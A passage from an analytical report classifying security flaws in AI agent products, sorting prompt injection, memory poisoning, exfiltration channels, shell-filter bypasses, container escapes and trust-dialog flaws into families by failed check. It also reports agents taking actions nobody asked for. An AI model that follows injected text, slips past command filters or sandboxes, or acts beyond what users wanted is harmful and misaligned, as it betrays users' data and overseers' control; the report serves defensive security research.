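OpenClaw's reporting rules may not be the whole explanation, because people complaining on Reddit do not have to follow them. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security-labelled GitHub issues. They kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern, and assigned them 521 weakness labels from the CWE catalogue. These labels were concentrated in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. This suggests that ordinary software flaws are common in OpenClaw whatever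 the project's reporting rules. But the CWE catalogue was built around ordinary software, so a complaint about a misled model may have been labelled as a more familiar type of flaw. Akhond and colleagues also did not check whether each reported weakness was exploitable.

### Changeable names used as proof of identity

OpenClaw's later flaws often resemble its earlier ones, and someone who had studied the earlier ones could have found many of the later ones. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 229 OpenClaw advisories to write rules for two programs that search source code for flaws. They then tested the rules on 217 advisories collected after the rules were finished. One program found 66.8% of the newer flaws, compared with 21.7% using standard rules, and the other found 75.1%, compared with 13.8%. The new rules were well targeted but also broad,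 and they raised many false alarms on live code.

One recurring flaw in OpenClaw could let strangers give the agent orders. The owner can list the people whose messages OpenClaw should accept. Messaging services assign each account a permanent ID, but the account's holder can usually change its display name or username. OpenClaw's code for several services, including Telegram, Discord and Google Chat, accepted a match on either the ID or the name, so a stranger could pass as a listed person by using that person's name.

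Suwansathit and colleagues found this cause in 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot. They don't give this figure for the 119 channel advisories in the April total, so the share may have changed.

The developers fixed this mainly by no longer accepting names. For Telegram, they also wrote a tool that replaces the usernames in owners' existing lists with permanent codes, so that legitimate contacts would not lose access. The old behaviour had been intentional, and one of OpenClaw's automated tests checked that a listed Telegram user could get in by username. After the repair, the developers changed that test to check that the user is refused.

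In another ten of the 35 advisories, the code failed to verify that a message came from the messaging service. It often exempted connections that appeared to be local, much as AutoGen Studio did in AutoJack. In the code for Twilio, a service for calls and text messages, skipping the check was an option that the documentation described as "less secure".

Suwansathit and colleagues blame the flaws on how OpenClaw grew. Developers built support for each of 15 services separately, with no shared way to identify a sender. The researchers argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws, which is true if it had identified senders by their permanent code. A function that used names would have given every channel the flaw, although a single repair would then have fixed them all.

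All 13 flaws come from OpenClaw, a single project whose developers can copy each other's code, but the mistake has also appeared elsewhere. Anthropic's Chrome extension similarly accepted a web address as proof of who had sent a command.

### Commands judged by their text

OpenClaw lets its owner approve certain commands to run without a prompt. The harness checked whether a command was on the approved list by examining its text. But a shell, the program that runs typed commands, interprets the text first, which can change what the command does. A command could therefore pass the check and then do something the owner had not approved.

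Between 22 and 24 February, OpenClaw's developers fixed three flaws of this kind as separate bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that the harness could determine what a command would do from its text. One fix required a new module, which suggests that the original design did not provide for that case. The researchers attribute a large family of command policy flaws to the same assumption, but they demonstrate this in detail for only these three, so it is uncertain how many of the 77 advisories share the cause.

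They recommend that the harness work out how the shell will interpret a command and refuse anything it cannot interpret with confidence. Alternatively, the harness could run approved programs directly, without a shell. This would remove the difference in interpretation, but the agent could no longer combine programs in one line.

Outside evidence comes from a study of denylists, the lists of forbidden commands that many coding agents use. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) introduces ShellSieve, a system for testing them. A language model proposes other commands that might have the same effect as a forbidden one, and ShellSieve runs them in a sandbox to check. The study covered 1,709 denylists that developers had published on GitHub, containing 13,332 rules. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block the operations they were meant to block. Rashidi attributes the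 range to differences between classes of bypass.

Chen and Lin grouped projects by how much attention each received, and more than 44.4% of the lists in every group had gaps. They also found a gap in a list built into Claude Code and reported it to Anthropic. Inexperience alone therefore does not explain the gaps. Some list writers had not thought of less familiar commands, while others had left out commands with legitimate uses. Completing a list would require an average of 217 more commands, and few developers would write or maintain that many. The alternative is to ask the user about anything doubtful, but Chen and Lin cite data showing that users approve 93% of such requests.

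ShellSieve does not test the exact fault in OpenClaw. It looks for commands missing from lists of forbidden ones, while the three February flaws concerned approved commands. It also covers only seven kinds of file operation, and it has to use the commands on each list to infer what the list's author wanted to block. Both studies still conclude that a command's text is an unreliable guide to its effect.

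A survey of 11 open-source agents by Adversa AI, the security company behind TrustFall, offers a closer comparison. Command filters failed in ten of them because the shell interpreted commands differently from the filter, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Only Continue, a coding agent, blocked every attack Adversa tried. Adversa has an interest in alarming results, but failures in ten products are hard to attribute to the habits of OpenClaw's developers.

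### The same pattern in other agents and frameworks

On 5 August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of Check Point presented eleven flaws in six agent frameworks at the Black Hat conference. *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* (Callahan, 2026) lists the frameworks as LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. Most of the flaws were of decades-old types, such as failure to keep a program within its permitted folders and unsafe deserialization (loading saved data in a way that can run code hidden in it).

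LangGraph saves an agent's progress so that the agent can resume later. Two flaws in it together let an outsider run code on the server without having to mislead a model. The outsider could use SQL injection to add a false entry to the saved states that the database returned, and unsafe deserialization then ran the code in that entry. Check Point says only companies that hosted LangGraph themselves, used particular storage components and let users supply a search filter were at risk. LangGraph's developers have fixed both flaws and a related one.

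*The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), a commentary on the presentation, argues that security research has concentrated on prompts and neglected the code around the model. The LangGraph flaws and OpenClaw's figures support this, but the attack on Microsoft Agent Framework also involved prompt injection. Injected text from one user could place malicious data in a saved session, and that data could run as code when another user returned to an earlier point. Forkast's *When the Framework Itself Becomes the Attack Surface* (2026) gives the presentation's subtitle as "Post-Injection Exploitation Across AI Agent Frameworks", so Porat and Tal evidently saw prompt injection and flaws in the surrounding code as connected.

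Microsoft strengthened its framework and paid the researchers $10,000, but issued no CVE because the product was not yet generally available. Google initially disputed the flaw in its kit, then made changes and paid a bounty, but that flaw also had no CVE as of 6 August. A count of CVEs would have missed both. Check Point's work is good evidence that old flaws are common in agent frameworks. It is weaker evidence for the two causes found in OpenClaw, because the flaws it describes involve neither changeable names nor command filters.

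*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, a broader study by Shen, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, covers 221 flaws from 50 popular open-source agent applications. The researchers searched developers' issue lists as well as the CVE database and published advisories, so their collection includes flaws that developers had fixed without announcing them.

Their account of the repairs supports the point about judging commands by their text. Developers had tried to repair 159 of the 221 flaws, but 43 of the 159 were still exploitable. In 24 of those 43, the repair was a filter for unsafe input that attackers could get around. One LangChain component ran Python code that a model had written, and its developers kept adding forbidden constructs to a filter as researchers found ways past it. They eventually conceded that this approach could not guarantee safety and moved the component to a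 package marked as experimental. Allowing only a short list of operations would have been safer but would have made the component much less useful.

The Fudan study also helps explain the 2.3% in OpenClaw. Shen and colleagues found 95 flaws in user interfaces and 68 in tools, but only five in the handling of prompts and three in the part that runs the model. Those eight make up 3.6% of the total, close to OpenClaw's figure. But an attacker could exploit 82 of the flaws (37.1%) only through the prompts, the model or the documents an application retrieves. Most of these were in the tools, including 52 that arose because the application passed the model's output to a tool without checking it properly. A count by location assigns those 52 to the tools, even though an attacker has to mislead the model to exploit them.

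## Sorting the cases into families

Counting flaws by location, as the Fudan researchers did, can hide why they exist. To be useful to developers, a classification has to sort flaws by cause, because two leaks with the same effect may need different repairs. Developers should be able to tell from a flaw's category what to repair, and two people who read the same disclosure should choose the same category.

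Security researchers have tried to sort flaws into families since the 1970s. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), Bishop and Bailey wanted a scheme that gave each flaw exactly one place, as the classification of animals does for each species. Designers could then use past flaws to anticipate new ones and see which large groups deserved the most effort. But each of the three schemes the paper examined let the same flaw go in several places.

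*Vulnerabilities Analysis* (Bishop, 1999) illustrates the problem with a flaw made famous by the Internet worm of 1988. The program fingerd, which answered requests for information about a computer's users, did not check the length of the name it received. An overlong name could overwrite the part of memory that recorded where fingerd should resume, and so make the computer run the attacker's program. An analyst using one scheme from the 1970s could class this as a failure to check input by focusing on fingerd, a breakable limit by focusing on the sender, or an authorisation failure by focusing on the operating system. EchoLeak presents the same difficulty, because the people responsible for Copilot's model, its link filter and its list of permitted sites could each have correctly described a different flaw.

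Bishop stopped trying to find a single place for each flaw and instead broke it into yes-or-no conditions that must all hold for an attack to work. The fingerd flaw had four, including the missing length check and the computer's ability to run data as instructions. Flaws that share a condition belong to the same class, so one flaw can belong to several classes. Removing any one condition stops every attack that depends on it. Bishop offered this as a hypothesis and conceded that he had not solved the problem of point of view.

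### What the existing schemes sort on

OWASP's list for agents sorts by risk. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced its ten entries:

- goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
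- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

Some of these are close to causes, but unexpected code execution is an effect, and a cascading failure describes how far the damage spreads. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file EchoLeak under goal hijack. That label fairly describes what happened to the model, but it would not lead a developer to the Teams service through which the data left. The tool misuse entry has a similar problem. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it covers misuse that results from "ambiguous prompts, over-privilege, or poisoned inputs", and these causes need different repairs.

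The list is a good checklist for a company that wants to know what could go wrong, but it works less well for counting. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) applied it to 487 public incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations. They found at least one OWASP entry for each of the 451 records within the list's scope, and marked the other 36 as outside it. The entries overlap and a record can have several, so this coverage is less impressive than it sounds. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues do not use the entries to estimate how common or dangerous anything is.

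CWE, the catalogue of weakness types, sorts flaws by the weakness in the software. MITRE, which maintains it, tells people to label a flaw by its most specific root cause, not its consequence. In principle this is what a developer needs, but the labels are uneven in quality. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks the US government database's labels for 15,556 flaws in open-source software, using an automated auditor that reads each flaw's advisory, patch and code. The database's label exactly matched the auditor's choice in 49.7% of cases and was a defensible alternative in another 31.4%. In 564 cases, or 3.6%, the label seemed to contradict the evidence, and manual review confirmed 434 of these.

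A recurring error was labelling a flaw by its consequence instead of its cause. For example, a program reused a number that its encryption method requires to be unique, and the database labelled the flaw as exposure of sensitive information. The auditor chose the right label for only 85 of 100 flaws that people had classified by hand, so the 49.7% is a rough figure. Nong and colleagues also found that label quality varied more with the organisation that assigned the record than with the year, the programming language or the severity. This matters particularly for agent products, because their vendors often assign the records for their own flaws.

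MITRE's CWE entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, fits agents poorly. It classifies prompt injection as a kind of command injection and describes a product whose prompts leave the model unable to tell the user's input from the developer's instructions. That description suits a chatbot whose user is the attacker, but an agent's user is more often the victim of malicious text from someone else. MITRE also rates cleaning up user input as highly effective, which is hard to reconcile with David C's point that a model has no separate channel for data.

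People do use the entry, but CIRCL lists only 29 flaws under it, the latest from November 2026, compared with OpenClaw's 470 advisories. A GitLab flaw among the 29 fits the entry well. According to CIRCL's copy of the record, it could let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and cause commands to run under other users' names, and GitLab fixed it in October.

The OpenClaw study sorts advisories by location and stage of attack. A project's managers can use the location to decide which developers to call. Suwansathit and colleagues put 17 advisories under the container in their February count but discuss 17 sandbox advisories as part of tool dispatch, even though location ought to be the easiest property to agree on. They identified causes, such as the use of changeable names as proof of identity, by reading the developers' fixes rather than from the grid of locations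 and stages.

### A review that sorts by decisive cause

The review *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to sorting by cause. It screened 186 sources, kept 98 and extracted 284 distinct attacks. It assigns each attack to exactly one of eight classes by its decisive causal mechanism. Separate fields record how the attacker's content got in, what activated it and what damage followed.

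| Class | Sources | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and the action layer | 21 | 70 (24.6%) |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 38 | 57 (20.1%) |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 17 | 51 (18.0%) |
| Poisoning of memory or searchable documents | 21 | 34 (12.0%) |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 10 | 24 (8.5%) |
| Backdoors activated by a trigger | 14 | 19 (6.7%) |
| Attacks between agents | 12 | 18 (6.3%) |
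| Manipulation of goals, tasks and plans | 4 | 11 (3.9%) |

Truong-Le and colleagues stress that the percentages reflect what researchers have written about, not what attackers do most. Some of the classes are not causes. "Computer-use and coding agents" is a kind of product, and a supply chain is a route by which something harmful arrives. The scheme also has no class for outbound channels, because it records data theft as an impact. EchoLeak would probably go under prompt injection, much as it does in OWASP's list.

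The review is unusual in reporting how often its coders agreed. Two people classified the attacks independently and chose the same class for 125 of the 159 attacks they could compare, or 78.6%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement that would have happened by chance. It is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders reached, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Their kappa was 0.75, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 15% of the attacks. The correction matters most when nearly every source has the same value. On one such field, the coders agreed 99% of the time but had a kappa of about zero.

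A kappa of 0.75 is respectable, but it leaves out an earlier disagreement. Before the coders considered causes, they often disagreed about what counted as one attack. One coder found 280 attacks and the other found 251, and only 164 of the 367 different attacks appeared on both lists.

They agreed even less about safeguards. When they recorded which component or action each one protects, they gave the same answer only 40.9% of the time (kappa 0.37). The literature gives them little evidence to work with. The 98 sources describe 452 safeguards and make 660 explicit links between a safeguard and an attack, but report tests of only 278 links. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32 of the 278, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Most safeguards aim to prevent attacks (247) or detect them (141). Another 48 contain the damage, 14 repair a compromised system and two help with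 recovery afterwards.

### Six families, by failed check

This report sorts the main public cases into six families by which check the product failed to make, because a developer can act more easily on a missing check than on a broad cause such as "misplaced trust".

| Family | Failed check | Public cases | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSS-to-injection chain | Can an outsider run a script on a site that may command the agent? | ShadowPrompt, one route into Comet | Fix the web page and shorten the list of trusted sites |
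| Overbroad origin trust | Who sent this command? | ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed, BragJack, Comet, Atlas, AutoJack | Trust fewer sites, permit fewer requests, or require a login or an approval outside the page |
| Tool confusion | Is this the tool that the model chose and the user approved? | WeKnora, Cursor's poisoned tool descriptions, MCPoison | Give tools unique names and ask again after a change |
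| Memory poisoning | Did the user want this text in memory? | SpAIware, ZombieAgent, MemoryTrap | Limit what a memory entry can do |
| Outbound channel | Can this permitted route carry private data out? | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, SpAIware, name lookups in Claude Code and ChatGPT | Close the route |
| Premature project trust | Has the user agreed to let this file take effect, and does the agreement still hold? | CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 in Claude Code, CVE-2025-53773 in Copilot, MCPoison | Wait for the user's answer and ask again after a change |

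The last column lists vendors' usual repairs, which are not always enough. The repairs for memory poisoning, for instance, did not change the check that had failed.

Every XSS-to-injection chain in the top row also belongs in the second row, overbroad origin trust, because the product accepts the script's command based on the address it comes from. The two rows could be merged, but keeping the chains separate is useful because the web flaw may belong to another company, as it did in ShadowPrompt, and that company needs to be told. Atlas belongs only in the second row because the attack on it bypassed the language model.

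Many OpenClaw flaws fit none of the six families. The clearest examples are the command filters that misjudged what a shell would do, but the sandbox flaws don't fit either. OpenClaw passed settings to Docker, a program for running software in isolated containers, without checking them. Someone who could influence those settings could open a way out of the container, and the developers had to write a new module to reject dangerous ones. Suwansathit and colleagues also describe eight flaws in which OpenClaw checked whether a file lay inside a permitted folder before working out where the file really was. In seven more, it checked a size limit only after setting aside the memory. In others, messaging code wrote secret tokens into logs.

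Advisories about command policy and the container make up 116 of OpenClaw's 470, so the six families probably miss at least a quarter of the total. Command filters should have their own family, because Adversa's survey found the same mistake in unrelated products. Path errors and memory exhaustion don't need new families, because they are common in all kinds of software and CWE already has adequate types for them.

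OpenClaw's changeable display names are harder to classify. A display name is not an origin, so strictly this flaw falls outside overbroad origin trust, but the failed check is the same. Widening the family to "unverified sender" would include it, along with Cursor's built-in browser, which let any page write in the user's prompt box, and the SearchLeak link, whose request Copilot treated as the user's own. The wider family would be just as coherent, but its advice to developers would be only "check the sender", which could mean using permanent account codes, requiring a login or noticing that a link filled in the text, depending on the product.

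### Cases with more than one cause

One way to find the cause of an attack is to ask what would have stopped it. Fixing either Arkose's scripting flaw or Anthropic's overlong list of trusted addresses would have stopped ShadowPrompt. The attack on Gmail would also have failed if the user had been logged out, but being logged in is not a flaw. Bishop would accept all three as conditions and see no need to choose between them. A developer needs a shorter list, and can get one by keeping only the conditions that a responsible party should have prevented. That removes the Gmail login but leaves both flaws.

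The two companies fully fixed only the scripting flaw. If ShadowPrompt had been classified only as a web scripting flaw, its record would have looked closed in February, three months before ClaudeBleed became public.

Truong-Le and colleagues have explicit rules for such compound cases. They first decide whether there is one attack or several. Two attacks are separate if they use materially different mechanisms, target different parts of the system, or follow different processes because the attacker's access, the delivery or the trigger differs. New wording, another victim model or different damage is not enough. They then assign each attack one class, based on its mechanism rather than where the harm appears.

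The review's coders disagreed about a case in which a backdoor planted in a model took effect when the agent used a tool. One coder classed it as a tool attack because the harm appeared when the tool was used, and the other classed it as a backdoor. The final decision was backdoor, because using the tool only triggered the backdoor already in the model.

This rule is sensible, but it works poorly for SpAIware, which needs both the memory and outbound labels. The rule would classify the case only as memory poisoning, because the false memory was the mechanism and the image requests were where the harm appeared. But OpenAI stopped the theft by blocking those requests, so a developer who had only the memory label would have looked for the fix in the wrong place. With the outbound label alone, the developer might conclude that the problem was over, even though outsiders could still write to ChatGPT's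 memory.

MCPoison also belongs to two families, but here both labels describe the same failed check. Cursor ran a command other than the one the developer had approved, which is tool confusion. The command was in a project file that had changed since the approval, which is premature project trust. Asking for approval again after any change fixed both problems.

A workable rule for compound cases is to give a flaw one label for each check that failed and to record its effect separately. Kumar and colleagues record effects well, classing EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

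Several cases belong to more than one of the six families, so adding the family counts together would give a total higher than the number of flaws. The separate counts can still be used to compare families. The eight classes in *Agents of Chaos* add up to 284 because each attack appears in only one class.

The effect of using several labels on agreement is less clear. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a user's files and tools, uses separate categories for how a risk enters and what effect it has. In its test, 20 volunteers with relevant experience classified 11 scenarios without seeing the intended answers. The most common answer was the intended one for every scenario, and agreement was 0.841 on a version of kappa for more than two people. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 85 papers,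 reports a kappa of 0.88 for vulnerability type on a sample of 15.

Both figures are higher than the 0.75 in *Agents of Chaos*, but the tasks were easier. The volunteers saw scenarios that the researchers had picked as representative, and the review's coders classified whole papers without having to decide how many attacks each contained. Nobody has run such a test on the six families. Two readers would probably put WeKnora in the same family, but they might well disagree about MemoryTrap. A researcher writing for OWASP classifies MemoryTrap as memory poisoning, but a malicious package made the edits, so OWASP's supply chain entry also fits.

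### Is prompt injection a family?

Prompt injection could reasonably be considered a seventh family. It recurs in products from unrelated companies, and its underlying cause remains after every repair: a model cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart. It fits the definition of a vulnerability family more clearly than the outbound channels do. Truong-Le and colleagues give it its own class, which appears in more of their sources than any other. In 52 of the 57 attacks in this class, the malicious text takes effect as soon as the agent processes it, so these attacks unfold in a fairly uniform way.

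The argument against making the label a family is that it conveys too little about any particular flaw. SpAIware, EchoLeak, Cursor's poisoned tool descriptions and the Copilot settings flaw all needed a model to follow a stranger's text, but each vendor fixed something different. A family containing all four would cut across four of the six families, and a developer would learn from it only that models can be tricked. The label does still separate these flaws from MCPoison, MemoryTrap and the two Claude Code trust flaws, which a better-trained model would not have prevented because they needed no mistake by a model.

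Without a family for prompt injection, though, some attacks go unclassified. For example, an attacker could use an email to get an assistant to forward a contract with a permission it already has. This attack fits none of the six families because the assistant uses the right tool, nothing enters its memory, and the tool is meant to send data. Vendors' reporting rules often leave out such attacks too, so a classification built from published flaws has the same gap.

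The disagreement is about whether the product failed to make a check it should have made. David C cites a rule that a model reading a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges. If developers accepted that rule, an assistant that could still forward the contract would have failed a definite check, and such cases would form a family with an obvious repair. Few products follow the rule today, so for now it makes more sense to treat prompt injection as a condition common to several families and to record it as a yes-or-no entry beside the family labels. SpAIware's record would then read "memory poisoning, outbound channel; prompt injection: yes", and MCPoison's would read "tool confusion, premature project trust; prompt injection: no".

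## Whether the families have structural causes

Flaws in the same family involve the same failed check, but a check can fail for many reasons. The developers may have been in a hurry, copied an older tool or made an ordinary programming mistake. A family has a structural cause if something in the design of agent products keeps producing the flaw even after vendors repair individual instances.

It is easy to find such a cause after the event, so the claim needs predictions that could fail. If a family has a structural cause:

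- products from unrelated teams should have similar flaws
- new flaws with the same cause should appear after a vendor repairs one
- products with a different design should have fewer of them

Recurrence alone can't show whether the families have structural causes, because hurried developers could repeat each other's mistakes without sharing a design. Comparisons between designs are more useful, but there are fewer of them.

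### Similar flaws in unrelated products

Overbroad origin trust fits this prediction well. The BragJack attacks worked on browser agents from five companies, and OpenAI's Atlas adds a sixth company. Outbound channel flaws have affected Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Premature project trust has affected Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds Google's Gemini CLI, which automatically trusted project folders when it ran without a user present. Google confirmed that flaw. Adversa had reported similar behaviour in Claude Code, but Anthropic declined the report.

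These teams are more closely related than they look. Nearly all the browser agents run on Chromium, so they share a system for passing messages between pages and extensions. Coding agents inherited their folder prompts from older developer tools, and MCP gives many products the same kind of tool description. A shared component can itself be a structural cause, but that cause lies in the component and has little to do with agents as such.

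The sampling is a bigger problem because researchers usually report the products they broke and leave out the ones they couldn't, so their reports don't show what share of products are vulnerable. Adversa AI's survey of command filters is better evidence because the company picked popular open-source agents that run shell commands by default, then tested them all. SC Media reported that the filters failed in ten of the eleven agents.

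Zenity's prompt injection attacks in August also succeeded on products from five makers. Notebookcheck lists the products as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge, but does not report whether Zenity tried any others. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding the same week, according to CTech.

### New flaws after a repair

Anthropic repaired the Claude extension several times without establishing who was sending the commands, and it fixed at least four flaws around Claude Code's trust dialog. Microsoft closed at least five routes for getting data out of Copilot between May 2025 and November 2026. The public cases of tool confusion show no comparable series of fixes. They include one name collision in WeKnora and one approval flaw in Cursor, but no repeat of either.

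Part of this pattern comes from attention, since a published flaw shows other researchers where to look. A product with one famous flaw will probably have more reported, so how a later attack works is better evidence of a structural cause than the number of attacks. LayerX's attack on the Claude extension relied on what the January repair had left unchanged, and SearchLeak used a permitted site in the same way as EchoLeak. More searching would explain why researchers found these flaws so quickly, but not why the flaws still existed.

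### Where the design differs

The Dynatrace study of tool poisoning comes closest to an experiment. In it, the framework that rejects duplicate tool names blocked every attack that relied on one. Name collisions therefore result from a design choice, but a developer can reverse it with a small rule.

Command filters also fit the prediction, although the evidence comes from a single product with a different design. Of the eleven agents Adversa tested, only Continue resisted the attacks, and it evaluates commands differently from the other ten. SecurityWeek reports that none of 21 attempted bypasses got through it without permission, though the researchers call its design "not perfect".

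Brave's assistant avoids the route used in ShadowPrompt, but it may be safer only because it has fewer powers than its rivals. In one test from *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), four of seven products that use MCP refused to take the harmful step, two took it and one tried but failed. The refusals are also hard to interpret, because they could have come from the models, the harnesses or both.

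Prompt injection is hard to explain by structure alone. Every current model reads instructions and data as one stream, yet the Dynatrace study found very large differences between models. Training evidently affects how often attacks on this shared weakness succeed, but the MemGhost results suggest it may not stop a determined attacker.

Nobody has tested this prediction for memory poisoning, because no product in the public cases is designed to keep outside content out of memory. Direct comparisons are generally rare. Rashidi reviewed five papers on isolating agents and six on controlling their permissions, and found none that tested one approach against the other on a shared benchmark. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) is a start, since it runs the same tasks in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

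### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* looks for common causes by comparing eleven attacks with five established principles of computer security:

- Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs.
- Tamper resistance means that attackers cannot alter the trusted parts that enforce the rules.
- Complete mediation means checking every request against the rules.
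- Secure information flow means that sensitive information does not reach untrusted places, even indirectly.
- The "human weak link" principle means designing for users, administrators and developers who make mistakes.

The table below marks the principles that each attack broke, according to the paper's own table.

| Attack | Least privilege | Tamper resistance | Complete mediation | Secure information flow | Human weak link |
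|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot data theft | yes | | yes | yes | |
| Devin, exposed ports | yes | | | yes | |
| ChatGPT memory (SpAIware) | | yes | | yes | |
| Amp, command execution | | yes | | yes | |
| DeepSeek account takeover | | | yes | yes | |
| Command-line tools (Terminal DiLLMa) | | | yes | yes | |
| ChatGPT Operator | | | | yes | yes |
| Devin, leaked secrets | yes | | | yes | |
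| Cursor (AgentFlayer) | yes | | | yes | |
| Claude Code, name lookups | yes | | | yes | |
| Computer-use agents (AI ClickFix) | yes | | | yes | yes |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 2 |

A principle that every attack violates cannot explain why these attacks worked and others failed. An explanation would require a comparison with failed attacks or with products that resisted attacks, and the table includes neither.

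The perfect score is also partly due to a broad definition. The paper defines secure information flow as keeping secrets from leaking, but it counts the principle as broken when Devin, a coding agent, "accepted instructions received from an unknown origin". That reading covers incoming text as well as outgoing data, so nearly any successful indirect prompt injection breaks the principle. Under the narrower definition, at least two attacks would no longer count as violations. The attack on Amp, another coding agent, and the AI ClickFix attack both ended with the agent running an attacker's commands, and neither required leaking a secret.

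Nine out of eleven would still be a lot, but the sample is narrow. According to the reference list, ten of the eleven attacks come from Johann Rehberger, who often looks for ways to make agents leak data, and the other comes from Zenity. Attacks chosen like this can show that the problem exists in products from several companies, but not how large a share of agent flaws it accounts for.

The marks involve judgement too, and the paper's text does not always match its table. The text says SpAIware broke least privilege, because the ChatGPT app could contact any server whether or not the user's request required it, but the table leaves that cell blank. For AgentFlayer, the text names four principles but the table marks two. For Operator, the text names only information flow, but the table also marks human weakness. If the table followed the text, least privilege would have seven marks instead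 of six.

The least-privilege column is more informative because its entries vary. It separates the attacks in which an agent had more access than its task needed from those in which the access was reasonable and something else failed. The information-flow column is more useful for thinking about remedies, since a product that enforced the principle in both directions would have stopped all eleven attacks. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to enforce it for a language model.

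### Four root causes from 39 papers

Rashidi starts from research papers instead of attacks. The review sorts 39 papers on the security of coding agents into 17 categories, then asks what defect each category responds to. It arrives at four root causes:

- Nothing structural separates untrusted content from instructions.
- A product checks authorisation once and relies on it from then on.
- A permission covers a type of action, without regard to whether the user wants that action now.
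- Researchers test defences against attacks they made up themselves.

The last of these criticises research, so it cannot cause a flaw in a product. The other three match some of the families. Missing separation explains poisoned tool descriptions. Lasting authorisation explains MCPoison and servers that change a tool's description after approval. The gap between what is permitted and what the user wants helps explain how Claude Code leaked a key through a command on its approved list.

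That gap also appears when there is no attacker. Rashidi summarises an experiment of about 7,500 runs that counted how often agents took actions nobody had asked for. The rate on Claude Code rose from 0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do. The agent had permission for those actions, so a permission check would have let them through.

Rashidi calls the four causes "an interpretive lens", which is fair. Eight of the 17 categories map to one cause, six to two, and three to none. Another reader could map the categories differently, and Rashidi has released the underlying file so that others can try. The corpus includes an earlier version of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, so agreement between the two works is not independent evidence.

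### Hurried products and ordinary bugs

Agent products are young, and some of their flaws, such as the missing login check in AutoJack, look like the result of haste. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that many of the flaws Rehberger published in August 2025 were still unfixed after the 90 or 120 days he had given the vendors. Overworked teams or low priorities could explain the delay, but so could the lack of a good fix.

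Haste is probably not the main cause. If it were, each kind of flaw should become rarer as a product matures. This has not happened with Copilot, even though Microsoft has more experience repairing software than almost anyone. Haste also does not explain why OpenClaw accepted changeable names, since that was deliberate.

The case for ordinary bugs is stronger. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models, and found no new class of weakness in the code. The most common types were code injection (24 cases), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22), all much older than AI agents. Traditional vulnerabilities were also more common than tool poisoning in a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that Rashidi summarises, affecting 7.2% of servers compared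 with 5.5%.

Shifat and colleagues then reread 100 of the advisories using OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, and this time they found recurring patterns. Supply chain risks appeared in 44%, excessive agency (giving a model too much freedom to act) in 20% and prompt injection in 18%, and 37% showed more than one risk. In one example, the official label, code injection, correctly describes the defect, but the record has no field to show that an attacker would reach it through prompt templates and text the model had generated.

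A flaw can therefore be an ordinary bug and still have a structural cause. For example, Trail of Bits argues that each tool a browser agent uses moves data between zones the browser would normally keep apart, which makes old web flaws possible again. The ordinary-bug explanation is enough for WeKnora's ambiguous underscore and most of OpenClaw's path and memory errors, but it does not explain why six companies accepted commands based on a web address.

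The 295 advisories are also a poor sample of agent products. Shifat and colleagues found them by keyword search, and some cover general-purpose libraries and programs for running models. Finding no new weakness class is also less surprising than it sounds, given the limits of the CWE catalogue.

### What the record leaves out

Selective reporting could distort all of this evidence. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI-related flaws. Among model providers, 8% lacked a channel and 48% mentioned such flaws. A flaw in a large provider's product is therefore more likely to reach the public record than a similar one in a small company's product.

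Acceptance also varied by the kind of flaw. Where policies took a position, they accepted 91% of the flaws defined by a broken security goal, such as unauthorised access to data. They accepted prompt injection in ten of 14 cases and jailbreaks in three of 11. A company may fix a kind of flaw that its policy omits. Cursor's policy did not mention AI flaws, but the company had repaired one involving prompt injection. Still, researchers who want to be paid have good reason to report a failed permission check before a prompt injection sent by email.

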